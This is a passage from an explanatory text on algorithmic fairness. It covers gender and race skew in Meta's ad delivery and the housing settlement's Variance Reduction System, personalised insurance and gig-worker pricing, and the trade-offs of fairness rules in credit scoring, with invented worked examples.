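The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score is a rating of the ad's text and image. Meta's machine learning controls all three quantities, and the advertiser sees none of them. When an advertiser pays by the click, the bid multiplied by the estimated click rate is the revenue Meta can expect from the slot, so ranking ads this way is close to ranking them by revenue.

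Suppose a warehouse bids $1 per click to advertise jobs to both men and women. Meta predicts that 2.2% of men and 2.0% of women will click, and the quality score adds $5 per thousand showings. The ad's total value is then $27 per thousand showings for men and $25 for women. If the best rival ad is equally likely to be worth anything from $23 to $33 per thousand, the warehouse wins 40% of the auctions for men and 20% of those for women. With 10,000 slots for each sex, men see the ad 4,000 times and women 2,000 times.

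So a 10% difference in predicted clicks has made the audience two-thirds male. These numbers are invented, and the effect would be smaller if rival bids varied more. But any auction amplifies small differences to some degree, because an ad worth slightly less than its rival isn't shown.

### Competition for women and predictions about interest

The ad can reach the same audience even when men and women are equally likely to click. If both click 2.0% of the time, the ad is worth $25 for either group. If rival advertisers pay $1 more per thousand to reach women, the ad wins 20% of the slots for men and 10% of those for women, and two-thirds of the people who see it are again men.

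In *Algorithmic bias?* (2019), Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker field-tested an ad for careers in science and engineering. They intended the ad to reach men and women equally, but fewer women saw it, because many advertisers want to reach younger women, which raises the price of showing them ads. Women who saw the ad were at least as likely as men to click on it, so lack of interest doesn't explain the gap.

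Ali and colleagues tested both mechanisms on Facebook by buying hundreds of ads for over $8,500. To study price, they ran identical ads for the same audience with different budgets. The audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones. Similarly, in the warehouse example, if a bigger budget allowed a bid of $1.30, the ad would win 80% of the slots for men and 70% of those for women, and the male share would fall from 67% to 53%. A small employer may therefore miss women whom a large one reaches with the same ad. Price alone can't explain why the measured audience became mostly female at high budgets, but women may also have supplied more of the available slots.

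The team then kept the targeting the same and changed the ad's content. Bodybuilding ads could reach audiences that were over 80% male, and cosmetics ads could reach audiences that were over 90% female. Audiences could be at least 85% Black for ads about hip-hop and over 80% white for ads about country music. The picture caused much of this difference. An ad with text aimed at men and a picture aimed at women reached women at the same rate as an ad with both aimed at women.

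To test whether these results reflected how viewers responded to each ad in its first hours, the researchers made the pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while the file still contained the image. Delivery still differed significantly between the stereotypically male and female pictures. Since viewers couldn't tell the squares apart, Facebook's software had very probably classified the images itself and used them to predict who would be interested.

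Job ads showed the same pattern. With identical targeting, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi company jobs reached an audience that was 75% Black. Some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was about 51% Black. These were the most extreme cases, and Ali and colleagues warn that their results describe only their own ads, not job or housing ads in general.

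Changing an ad's picture does not always prevent skewed delivery. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, describes a construction union that bought job ads featuring women and left the targeting neutral, but two-thirds of the audience was male.

### Ads for jobs with the same requirements

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested whether qualifications could explain gender differences in who sees job ads, as they might if more men than women are qualified for lumber jobs. They advertised pairs of jobs that need the same skills but whose existing workforces differ, such as delivering pizza for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and groceries for Instacart, where more are women. Facebook showed the ad for the job with the more male workforce to a more male audience. Qualifications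 can't explain that difference, because both jobs required the same ones.

They ran the same ads on LinkedIn and found no statistically significant skew by gender. A test of this size could have missed a small skew, but the result is still evidence that large platforms don't all have to skew the delivery of job ads by gender. However, LinkedIn may have better evidence of who wants a given job, because many of its users are there for their careers.

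In 2024 the same three researchers compared ads for public and for-profit colleges. Although the targeting was again neutral, Facebook showed ads for the public colleges disproportionately to white users and ads for the for-profit ones disproportionately to Black users. A Black user might see as many college ads as a white user, but for different colleges.

### The settlement and its formula

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with housing discrimination in March 2019. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system played a role, but experiments by Ali and colleagues soon provided some evidence that it did. The case ended with the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), in which Meta denied any wrongdoing but agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the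 Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's web page on the case.

The main change was the Variance Reduction System, which compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, with each person weighted by how many ads they saw. The actual audience is those who received the ad. For each group, Meta takes its share of the eligible audience's past ad showings and its share of this ad's showings. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

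variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

The variance is the fraction of showings that would have to move between groups for each group's share of showings to match its share of the eligible audience. In the warehouse example, men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men receive two-thirds of the showings and women receive one-third, so the variance is ½ × (1/6 + 1/6), or about 17%.

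Meta calculates one variance for sex, using what people put in their profiles, and another for race, using four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else. It doesn't record its users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and postal areas with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It then adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

The agreement also required targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance falls below 10% or 5%. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's results every four months. The table gives figures for ads shown more than 1,000 times, from Guidehouse's first report in 2023 and its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), which covers May to August 2024.

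| Variance limit | Target, 2023 | Achieved, 2023 | Target, 2024 | Achieved, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met each of the rising targets, but in 2024 about one in seven housing ads still exceeded the 10% limit for race.

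Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but it used per-ad totals that Meta had supplied. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data and found no problem big enough to change its conclusion. Meta had proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse bought no test ads and received no information about costs, so it had little way to check whether the totals were right or how the system affected advertisers.

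### Two ways to reach zero variance

The system adjusts bids while an ad is running. Meta periodically measures the ad's variance, and a machine-learning module raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer by applying a multiplier to it in the auction formula.

The module uses the latest variance measurement and a string of numbers that summarises the viewer, but it doesn't receive anyone's race or sex. It can shift the audience only if the viewer summary carries some information about race and sex. The remedy therefore depends on the same redundant encoding that makes it pointless to delete a column for race.

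For the warehouse ad, a multiplier of 1.1 for women would raise their total value to $27, the same as for men, and each sex would get 4,000 showings. A multiplier of 0.91 for men would lower their total value to $25, and each sex would get 2,000. Both adjustments bring the variance to zero, but the second cuts men's showings by 2,000 without adding any for women. This is levelling down, the problem that also arose with Northgate's loans. The settlement's targets allow it because they don't require the total number of showings to stay the same.

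Imana and colleagues found two more gaps in the targets. First, the targets count impressions, the number of times an ad appears, instead of reach, the number of different people who see it. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero.

The target also counts a small ad as much as a huge one. Meta could meet the 81% target for race without adjusting the largest 19% of ads. The researchers estimated the possible effect from 32,867 political ads, because Meta publishes the spending and reach of those ads. In that sample, exempting the largest 19% would have left 78.9% of all impressions unadjusted. The researchers had no evidence that Meta did this. Separate targets for small and large campaigns would prevent it, and the reviewer could check for it with data on how impressions are distributed across ads.

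*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers and enforcement agencies based on the same study, adds that the system covers only race and sex. The Fair Housing Act also protects people on grounds such as disability, religion and national origin.

### What happened to 36 pairs of ads

To see what the system did in practice, Imana and colleagues ran six ads twice, once with the system and once without. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and declaring one copy of each to be a housing ad switched the system on for that copy. They couldn't use real housing ads, because Meta may reject a housing ad that the advertiser hasn't declared.

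Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and appeared about 1,500 times on average. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which include race and gender, and each audience contained equal numbers of Black and white men and women. The researchers tested each of the six ads for race and for gender on three different audiences, for a total of 36 pairs.

The system greatly reduced the variance for race. In all 18 pairs tested for race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them the system brought it below 5%. For gender, the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs, so there was little to correct.

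These figures are partly circular. The researchers had no access to Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads were therefore bound to look fairly close to the baseline. But the shift in the audience doesn't depend on the estimate. The hair product ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system, and 43% to 44% Black on all three lists with it.

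Alongside this improvement, the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average with the system on, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. These are nearly the same finding, because on a fixed budget, reaching a tenth fewer people raises the cost per person by about 11%. Four of the six pairs for the hair product showed levelling down, meaning that both groups saw less of the ad. The two copies in each pair had to run on different audiences to avoid competing with each other, so competition from other advertisers could explain some of the difference in any one pair.

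The settlement covers only housing. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) announced that Meta had extended the system to job and credit ads in the United States in October 2023. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair product ad to be a job or credit ad, its audience was 55% to 60% Black, much closer to the result without the system, and the variance stayed above 10%. This check used only one ad, so it is weaker evidence than the main test. But Meta had no legal duty to meet the housing targets for job or credit ads, and the result suggests that it applied a looser standard to them.

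### Splitting the budget instead

The researchers also tried a much simpler method, dividing the $20 into four $5 campaigns for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. They compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. So at least some of the lost reach resulted from how Meta had built its system, and a fairer audience could have cost less.

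Employers can't simply adopt this method. Meta's developer document *Special Ad Categories* bars advertisers of housing, jobs or financial products from targeting by gender, and few advertisers know the race of their audience. Meta could split the budget itself using the estimates of race it already makes, but those are less accurate than the voter records used in the experiment. It would also be openly dividing people by race and sex, which raises further legal questions. Imana and colleagues present the method only as proof that a better design exists.

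### Meta's defence that the ads are relevant

According to Brody, Meta says that it shows people the ads most relevant to them and that any discrepancies will even out at scale. Brody formerly led the legal team that developed a case against Meta, and so is not a neutral source.

The relevance argument has some force. If women do click on lumber ads less often than men, an accurate model will predict that, and an advertiser who pays for clicks will get more of them by showing the ads to men. None of the audits shows that Facebook's click predictions are wrong. But clicks are a poor measure of how useful a job ad is to the person who sees it. Someone may need to see an opening several times before taking it seriously, and one application can matter more than many casual clicks.

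Brody answers with a principle from American transport law. In *Henderson v. United States* (1950), a railway defended segregated dining by pointing to limited demand from Black passengers. The Supreme Court held that the railway couldn't justify refusing a passenger service by saying that "on the average, persons like him are served." On this view, a woman who wants a lumber job has a complaint even if most women don't want one. The analogy isn't perfect, because the railway turned away a passenger who had asked for a seat, whereas Facebook's user hasn't asked for anything and can look for the job elsewhere. Still, the principle applies best where the prediction relies on what is typical of a group, as the experiment with transparent pictures suggests Facebook's does.

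The claim that discrepancies even out is weaker. Women may well see as many job ads as men overall, but seeing an ad for a cashier's job doesn't make up for missing one for a better-paid job. Brody also cites Carnegie Mellon University research in which 58% of neutrally targeted credit ads went to a greater percentage of men than women, although women used Facebook more and received more ads on average.

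If Meta wants ads to be relevant, it could ask people what they want, as Ebadolahi recommends for ads about economic opportunities. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users switch off relevance ranking for housing, job and credit ads while keeping it for everything else.

### Rulings in Washington, the Netherlands and France

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in a Washington, D.C. court on 11 February 2025 over how it delivers college ads. Like the 2024 audit, the complaint alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. On 24 July 2025 the judge refused to dismiss any part of the case, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*.

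The plaintiff argues that Facebook and Instagram are businesses open to the public, which must serve everyone equally, and that useful ads are part of the service, so users who are shown worse ads are served worse. The court held that the allegations, if proved, would amount to both intentional discrimination and unjustified disparate impact under the city's Human Rights Act. It also accepted that Meta could have deceived consumers if it misdescribed how its ads reach them.

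Meta also invoked Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what others publish. ECBAWM (2025), a law firm acting for the Equal Rights Center, reports that the judge rejected this argument too. Ali and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that evidence about ad delivery would make it harder for platforms to present themselves as neutral publishers.

At this stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the decision doesn't establish that Meta discriminated. No court appears to have ruled on the merits as of December 2026.

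In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body, concluded that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users. France's equality body, the Defender of Rights, reached a similar conclusion later that year and called the practice indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. Both cases began with test ads that the campaign group Global Witness bought. Neither body can force Meta to change its software, so the practical effect of the findings depends on whether Meta cooperates or a court takes them up.

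### After June 2026

The settlement was to last four years from the day the court entered it. The Justice Department gave 27 June 2026 as the end of court oversight, and there is no sign that either side sought an extension. Meta's duty to run the Variance Reduction System for housing ads appears to have ended on that date, along with the four-monthly reviews. The government's promise not to sue over the same allegations appears to have ended then too, but the government has permanently given up its claims over conduct before the settlement.

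It is unclear whether the system still runs. Meta had voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads, so it may have kept it for housing too. The rules on targeting outlasted the settlement. On 9 July 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, Meta's terms still required advertisers to declare housing, job and financial ads. But those rules limit what advertisers can choose, and the audits found skewed delivery even when the advertiser's choices were neutral.

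An outside researcher could repeat the test with 36 pairs fairly cheaply to find out whether declaring a housing ad still changes who sees it. The test needed only an ordinary advertiser's account.

### Does skewed delivery shape the next prediction?

Facebook uses people's responses to past ads to predict who will respond to new ones. It learns whether someone would click on an ad only if it shows them the ad, which is the problem of selective labels again. If it underestimates how likely women are to click on an ad, it could in principle show the ad to fewer women and so collect less of the evidence that would correct the estimate.

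Suppose women would click on the warehouse ad as often as men, 2.2% of the time, but Meta predicts 2.0%. The 2,000 showings to women would then produce about 44 clicks instead of the expected 40. Chance could easily explain four extra clicks in one campaign, but many similar campaigns would eventually reveal the error. If Meta predicted 1.8%, however, the ad's total value for women would be $23, and it would win none of their slots. Meta would then get no clicks from women and have no reason to revise its prediction. Meta would correct an overestimate sooner, because the ad would keep appearing to women and the data would show fewer clicks than predicted.

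A skew caused only by price is less likely to feed back in this way. A click rate is clicks divided by showings, so showing the ad to fewer women makes the estimate of their click rate less precise but doesn't lower it.

There is little evidence of this loop in Facebook's live system. The experiment with transparent pictures found a skew that viewers' reactions to the pictures couldn't have caused, so the software must have learned from earlier data to match certain kinds of pictures with certain kinds of viewers. But those data could reflect real differences in what people clicked on, the effects of earlier skewed delivery, or both. Each audit measured delivery over a short period, and none checked how the predictions changed after retraining.

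While it ran, the Variance Reduction System may have weakened any such loop for housing ads. When it raised bids for a group that was seeing too few ads, it would have collected clicks from people the ordinary auction passed over, but it would have gained no such information if it evened out delivery by showing fewer ads to other groups.

Meta could measure the feedback loop by showing a small, random share of job ads without regard to predicted clicks, then comparing the actual click rates of men and women with the predicted ones. If the predictions were too low mainly for groups that had seen few similar ads, the way Meta had delivered earlier ads would be the likely cause. Advertisers can't run this test because Meta doesn't show them its predictions.

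## Prices and pay calculated for each person

Someone who clicks on an advertisement may next see a price that software has calculated for them alone. People may object to that price even if the model behind it is accurate, because the model predicts how high a price each customer will accept. A better label fixed much of the problem with the hospital cost score, but it wouldn't help here because the firm wants to know who will pay more. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms also calculate pay for each trip, and they may be tempted to predict how little a worker will accept.

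### Two customers who cost the same to insure

Price optimisation means basing a price on a customer's predicted willingness to pay as well as the cost of serving them. Lenders can do it with interest rates. Insurers usually do it by estimating retention, the chance that a customer will renew after a price rise.

Tom and Priya are two invented drivers who use the same insurer. Each costs it £400 a year in expected claims and expenses. Tom checks a comparison site every year, while Priya lets her policy renew. The insurer's expected profit from each driver is the price minus £400, multiplied by the chance that the driver renews.

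| Renewal price | Chance Tom renews | Expected profit, Tom | Chance Priya renews | Expected profit, Priya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £420 | 90% | £18 | 98% | £20 |
| £450 | 70% | £35 | 96% | £48 |
| £480 | 40% | £32 | 94% | £75 |
| £520 | 10% | £12 | 90% | £108 |
| £560 | 2% | £3 | 80% | £128 |
| £600 | 0% | £0 | 60% | £120 |

The most profitable price is £450 for Tom and £560 for Priya, so she pays £110 more for the same risk. Every prediction in the table could be exactly right and she would still pay more. A more accurate model would only give a more precise estimate of the most each customer will pay.

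A rule requiring one price for both would hurt Tom as well as the insurer. If the insurer has three customers like Tom for every one like Priya, its most profitable single price in the table is £480. At that price, Priya saves £80, each customer like Tom pays £30 more or leaves, and the insurer's expected profit from the four of them drops from £233 to £171.

### Allstate's plan for Maryland

The most detailed public record of such pricing in American car insurance comes from a plan that never took effect. In 2013 the insurer Allstate asked Maryland's regulators to approve new premiums, and it later gave them figures for 92,792 policyholders. The Markup (2020), a technology news site, analysed the figures with the magazine Consumer Reports.

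Allstate had a new risk model that it considered more accurate than its old one. For some customers, the two models' premiums differed by thousands of dollars. Allstate said it wanted to avoid extreme changes that might make people switch insurers, so it proposed a slower transition. Each policyholder got a personal pricing factor, based partly on a prediction of how they would react to a price change.

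| Proposed change | Share of policyholders | What the new risk model indicated | What Allstate proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut, or no change | 52.5% | Median cut of $150 per six months | Median cut of $1.92, and never more than 0.5% |
| Small rise | 45.5% | Median rise of 21.8% | Up to 5% |
| Large rise | 2.0% | Rise of $381 or more | 9.5% to 20% |

Among customers due a big rise, whether they got 5% or 20% depended mainly on how much they already paid. Those paying more than about $1,884 for six months got 20%. The Markup called the result a "suckers list". Its reporters had no access to the retention model and inferred the pattern from the proposed prices, but a simple decision tree sorted policyholders into the three groups with 99.7% accuracy.

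One of The Markup's comparisons is weaker than it looks. Allstate's risk model indicated increases of about 22% for two 32-year-old men in the same county. The one paying $2,617 would have got a 20% increase, and the one paying $814 an increase of 4.8%. But the first man would still have paid slightly less than the model indicated. He could fairly complain about missing out on the concession the other man got, but that is a smaller complaint than being charged more than his risk justified.

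Customers who were already overpaying have the stronger case. One paid $6,150 when the new model indicated a price of $1,796, and Allstate proposed a reduction of $5.83. Fear of losing customers can't explain this, because a large price cut gives them no reason to leave. Allstate told Georgia's regulators that its rate changes were revenue neutral, and the withheld discounts could pay for the caps on other customers' increases. Customers who were overpaying would then be subsidizing a gradual increase for those who had paid too little.

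The policyholders facing large price rises under Allstate's plan were disproportionately men, people aged 41 to 62, and residents of areas where more than 75% of people were not white. Maryland rejected the plan as unfairly discriminatory. Allstate denied that its method was price optimisation, but The Markup found that it was using retention models to set prices in at least ten other states. The Markup (2022) later reported on documents alleging that Allstate had overcharged loyal customers in California by $1 billion. In 2015, California's insurance department had told insurers to stop using price optimisation, according to *Case Update* by Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group involved in the dispute. Allstate says it has never used the practice in California.

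### Britain's ban on charging loyal customers more

British insurers have used this kind of pricing. In 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates them, reported that some home and motor insurers raised prices each year for customers who renewed, a practice known as price walking. Most firms identified the customers least likely to switch and took that into account in their prices, and many of those customers did not know this.

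Since January 2022, insurers have not been allowed to quote renewing customers more than they would charge equivalent new ones, though they can still price by risk. In *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) compared prices before and after the rule took effect. They work for the FCA, so the regulator was assessing its own rule.

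Before the ban, existing home insurance customers paid £95.38 more than new ones on average, and after it they paid £49.17 more. In motor insurance, new customers paid £20.76 more than existing ones before the ban and £109.19 more after it. The FCA also counts this wider gap as a success. Existing motor customers are much safer risks than new ones and ought to pay less, but price walking had cancelled most of that advantage.

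The new motor gap opened mostly because new customers' prices rose by £111.14, while existing customers' prices rose by £22.71. Insurance prices were rising anyway in those years, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the ban. Chan and colleagues estimated that the reforms themselves lowered motor prices by £6.63 per policy. That would save customers about £1.6 billion over ten years, with a plausible range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had predicted £2.5 billion. The team found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices.

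So the evidence that the ban changed who pays is stronger than the evidence that it made insurance cheaper. Before the ban took effect, the FCA warned that people who regularly switched insurers, like Tom, could end up worse off.

### Uber drivers' pay before and after variable fares

A pay formula can produce unequal earnings even when it is the same for everyone. *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) used company data on more than a million Uber drivers in the United States. The pay formula took no account of sex, yet men earned about 7% more per hour. The paper attributes the whole gap to three differences: men had more experience on the platform, worked in more lucrative places and drove faster. Whether the gap is unfair depends partly on why those differences exist. For example, women who avoid a lucrative area because they feel unsafe there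 lose money, even though nobody set them a lower rate.

In Britain, Uber used to charge passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and then 25%, so drivers could work out what a trip would pay. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, under which it calculates the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers who had used their legal right to obtain their personal data from Uber. Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell by 14%, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. These figures count time spent waiting for a job and are before deducting costs such as fuel.

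Excluding waiting time, as Uber prefers, pay fell only 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91, so most of the overall decline came from longer unpaid waits. Drivers blamed Uber for recruiting too many people, which would lengthen waits under any pay formula. Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall. Their volunteers may have had more trouble with Uber than the typical driver.

The findings on Uber's share of fares relate more directly to the new pricing. Uber's average share per trip stayed at 25%, which matches its claim that its share is stable, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half the fare.

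Uber can keep more of what passengers pay without raising its average share per trip. For example, if it takes a flat 25% of a £10 fare and a £40 fare, it keeps £12.50. If it takes 10% of the smaller fare and 40% of the larger one, its average share is still 25%, but it keeps £17. The audit found that Uber did take larger shares of higher fares. What Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. However, the earlier figure includes 2020, when the commission was still 20%, so some of the increase predates dynamic pricing.

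Of the 114 drivers with complete records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The better-paid drivers tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered, which is weak evidence against the theory that Uber pays drivers less once it learns they will accept any trip.

It is unclear how much Uber tailors pay to each driver. Its chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was working towards "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", but the audit by Binns and colleagues did not test whether two drivers would get different offers for the same trip. Models using details such as distance, duration and time of day explained about 86% of the variation in pay in 2023, so pay still seems to depend mostly on the trip itself. The audit also cannot show whether dynamic pricing widened the pay gap between men and women, because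 96% of the drivers it covered were men.

### Instacart's price tests and the problem they solve

In September 2025, volunteers across the United States added the same groceries from the same shop to their baskets on the delivery platform Instacart at the same time. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. The average gap between an item's lowest and highest price was 13%, and the largest was 23%. One Washington supermarket had five prices for a dozen eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79.

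Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive think tank, ran the tests with Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union. Of 437 participants, 193 supplied usable data. Basket totals differed by about 7%, which the report converts into $1,200 a year for a household of four. That figure assumes the same household always gets the higher prices. If Instacart repeatedly assigns people to price groups at random, much of the difference would even out.

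Instacart said it assigned shoppers at random, without using personal data, and the results were consistent with that. Income, race, sex and age had no statistically significant relationship with the prices people saw, although a modest relationship might not show up in a sample this small. Instacart ended all the tests in December 2025, admitting that they had "missed the mark for some customers".

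These were therefore price experiments, not personal prices. Retailers ran them to find out what customers would pay, because a shop can observe demand only at the prices it has charged. Similarly, a lender sees repayment only from people it approved.

Suppose a shop buys jars of sauce for $2 each. Its model assumes that each $1 price increase loses five sales a week, but the true figure is ten.

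| Price | Sales the model predicts | Profit the model predicts | Actual sales | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | 25 | $125 | 25 | $125 |
| $6 | 30 | $120 | 35 | $140 |

The shop charges $7 and sells 25 jars, as predicted, so retraining on those sales confirms the mistake. Customers pay too much and the shop earns too little, and neither finds out unless the shop tries another price. Offering $6 to randomly chosen shoppers would reveal the error within weeks. This is called exploration, and the shoppers charged $7 help to pay for it. A retailer could reduce that unfairness by changing the price for everyone in one shop, but the comparison would be less reliable.

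Insurance adds other feedback loops. If yearly increases drive away customers who compare prices, those who remain will look more loyal in the next round of data. A customer's current premium can also affect the next one. Under Allstate's plan, a 5% increase would have raised a premium of $1,800 to $1,890, above the level at which 20% increases began. If Allstate had repeated the exercise, that customer could have faced a 20% increase just because of the first one.

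All of this is inferred from how the systems work. No published study appears to have measured the harm such a loop has done to customers or workers in a live system.

### Whether personal prices help poorer buyers

Economists have a serious argument for personal prices. Suppose a delivery costs a firm $4, and a rich household would pay up to $10 for it and a poor one up to $6. If the firm must set a single price, it earns most at $10, and the poor household goes without. With personal prices, the firm can serve both households at a profit.

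But the result depends on how much the poor household would pay. If it would pay $8, the best single price is $8 and both households buy. Personal prices then raise the rich household's bill to $10, while the poor one still pays $8. So personal prices help poorer buyers when a single price would have been too high for them, provided that people with less money are also the ones willing to pay less.

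*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023) gives some experimental support for the general idea. Dubé and Misra used a pricing experiment at ZipRecruiter, which sells job listings to employers. They estimated that more than 60% of customers would be better off with personal prices than with the most profitable single price, although customers as a whole would be worse off. But those customers were businesses, so the result is weak evidence about poor households.

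The cases above do little to support the argument. Nearly every American state requires drivers to have insurance, as Britain does, so personal premiums bring few new buyers into the market and mostly determine who pays more. The FCA found that people paying high premiums were less likely to understand insurance, which does not suggest that they were wealthy. On Instacart, prices had no clear relationship with income.

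Willingness to pay can also reflect a lack of alternatives. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives a hypothetical example of a food delivery company that charges more to customers whose data suggest they can't leave home, and such customers may well be poor.

Discounts for students and pensioners fit the economists' argument better. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the FTC that many retailers personalise prices to lower them, according to *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026). But a shop can offer a student discount openly, without predicting the most that any customer would pay.

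### American laws in late 2026

Apart from discrimination law, American rules on personalized prices either require firms to disclose them or ban them. New York State requires firms to notify customers when an algorithm set the price using their personal data. Groundwork Collaborative points out that the notice doesn't show which data the firm used or whether the price went up or down.

In August 2026, the FTC proposed more demanding disclosure. Where customers would not expect a personal price, a firm should also explain what the price is based on and which types of data it used. The draft does not ban personal pricing, and the FTC concedes that Congress has not given it the power to do so in all circumstances. The Future of Privacy Forum asked how the agency would decide that a personal price was "higher". This is hard to decide when a firm personalises every price, because there is no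 ordinary price to compare it with.

*NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) lists bans in New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland and Seattle. New Jersey's law covers groceries, according to *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (MediaPost, 2026). New York City's council passed a broader ban by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. The ban would take effect a year after becoming law. As of 14 November, it was still awaiting the mayor's signature, and a similar state bill had been awaiting the governor's signature since June.

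Lawmakers are acting on limited evidence. Smalley reports that many people believe supermarkets, airlines and ride-hailing companies set personal prices, but that there is little public proof. *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal* (Durbin, 2026) reports that Delta, JetBlue, Walmart and Instacart all deny using personal data to set individual prices. On 28 October the FTC ordered those four and five other companies, including Uber, to explain within 45 days how they set prices and, where relevant, gig workers' pay. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) notes that this is a market study and that the FTC is not accusing the companies of breaking the law.

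New York City's ban would miss most of the practices that researchers have documented. It exempts insurance, so it would not stop a plan like Allstate's. It applies only to prices based on personal data, which probably leaves out random tests like Instacart's. It also does not cover workers' pay. Colorado requires ride-hailing platforms to show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a trip. A bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in July 2025 would ban the use of personal data to set individual prices and wages.

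## Credit scoring and the price of lending more equally

Lenders also set personal prices, as interest rates, but first they decide whether to lend at all. A lender that wants to approve more people from a disadvantaged group has to accept applicants it would normally refuse, and it expects to lose money on them. Those loans may help or hurt the borrowers. The lender's loss and the effect on the borrowers both depend on how likely the borrowers are to repay, but the lender and the borrower break even at different probabilities of repayment.

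### Two break-even points

Suppose a lender earns *G* on a repaid loan and loses *L* on a default. An applicant who will repay with probability *p* brings in an expected *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the loss on a default to the profit on a repaid loan. Northgate, the invented lender, lost six times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, so its cut-off was 6/7, or about 86%. If a lender loses only four times as much as it earns, the cut-off is 4/5, or 80%.

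Liu, Dean and colleagues made a similar calculation for the borrower in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). They assumed that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a credit score and defaulting subtracts 150, on a scale from 300 to 850. If *p* is the probability of repayment, the expected change is 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 2/3, or about 67%. In the table, Northgate earns $100 on a repaid loan and now loses $400 on a default.

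| Chance of repayment | Northgate's expected profit | Expected change in the borrower's credit score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $50 | +53 |
| 80% | $0 | +30 |
| 75% | −$25 | +19 |
| 67% | −$67 | 0 |
| 40% | −$200 | −60 |

Applicants between 67% and 80% would gain from a loan on average, but Northgate refuses them because it would lose money on them. If a rule makes Northgate lend to more people, it will lend to these applicants first, because they cost it least. If the rule requires still more lending, Northgate will also have to lend to people below 67%, and those loans hurt both sides on average.

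### How a fairness rule can hurt the group it should protect

Liu and colleagues built a one-step model around this gap. The lender chooses a cut-off for each group. Borrowers' credit scores rise if they repay and fall if they default, while people who are refused keep the score they had. The outcome is the change in each group's average score.

Suppose a disadvantaged group B has 100 applicants, of whom 30 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 75% chance and 40 have a 40% chance. Northgate lends to the safest applicants first.

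| Share of group B approved | Average change in score, all 100 people | Northgate's profit on group B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (most profitable) | +15.8 | $1,500 |
| 60% | +21.4 | $750 |
| 80% | +9.4 | −$3,250 |
| 100% | −2.6 | −$7,250 |

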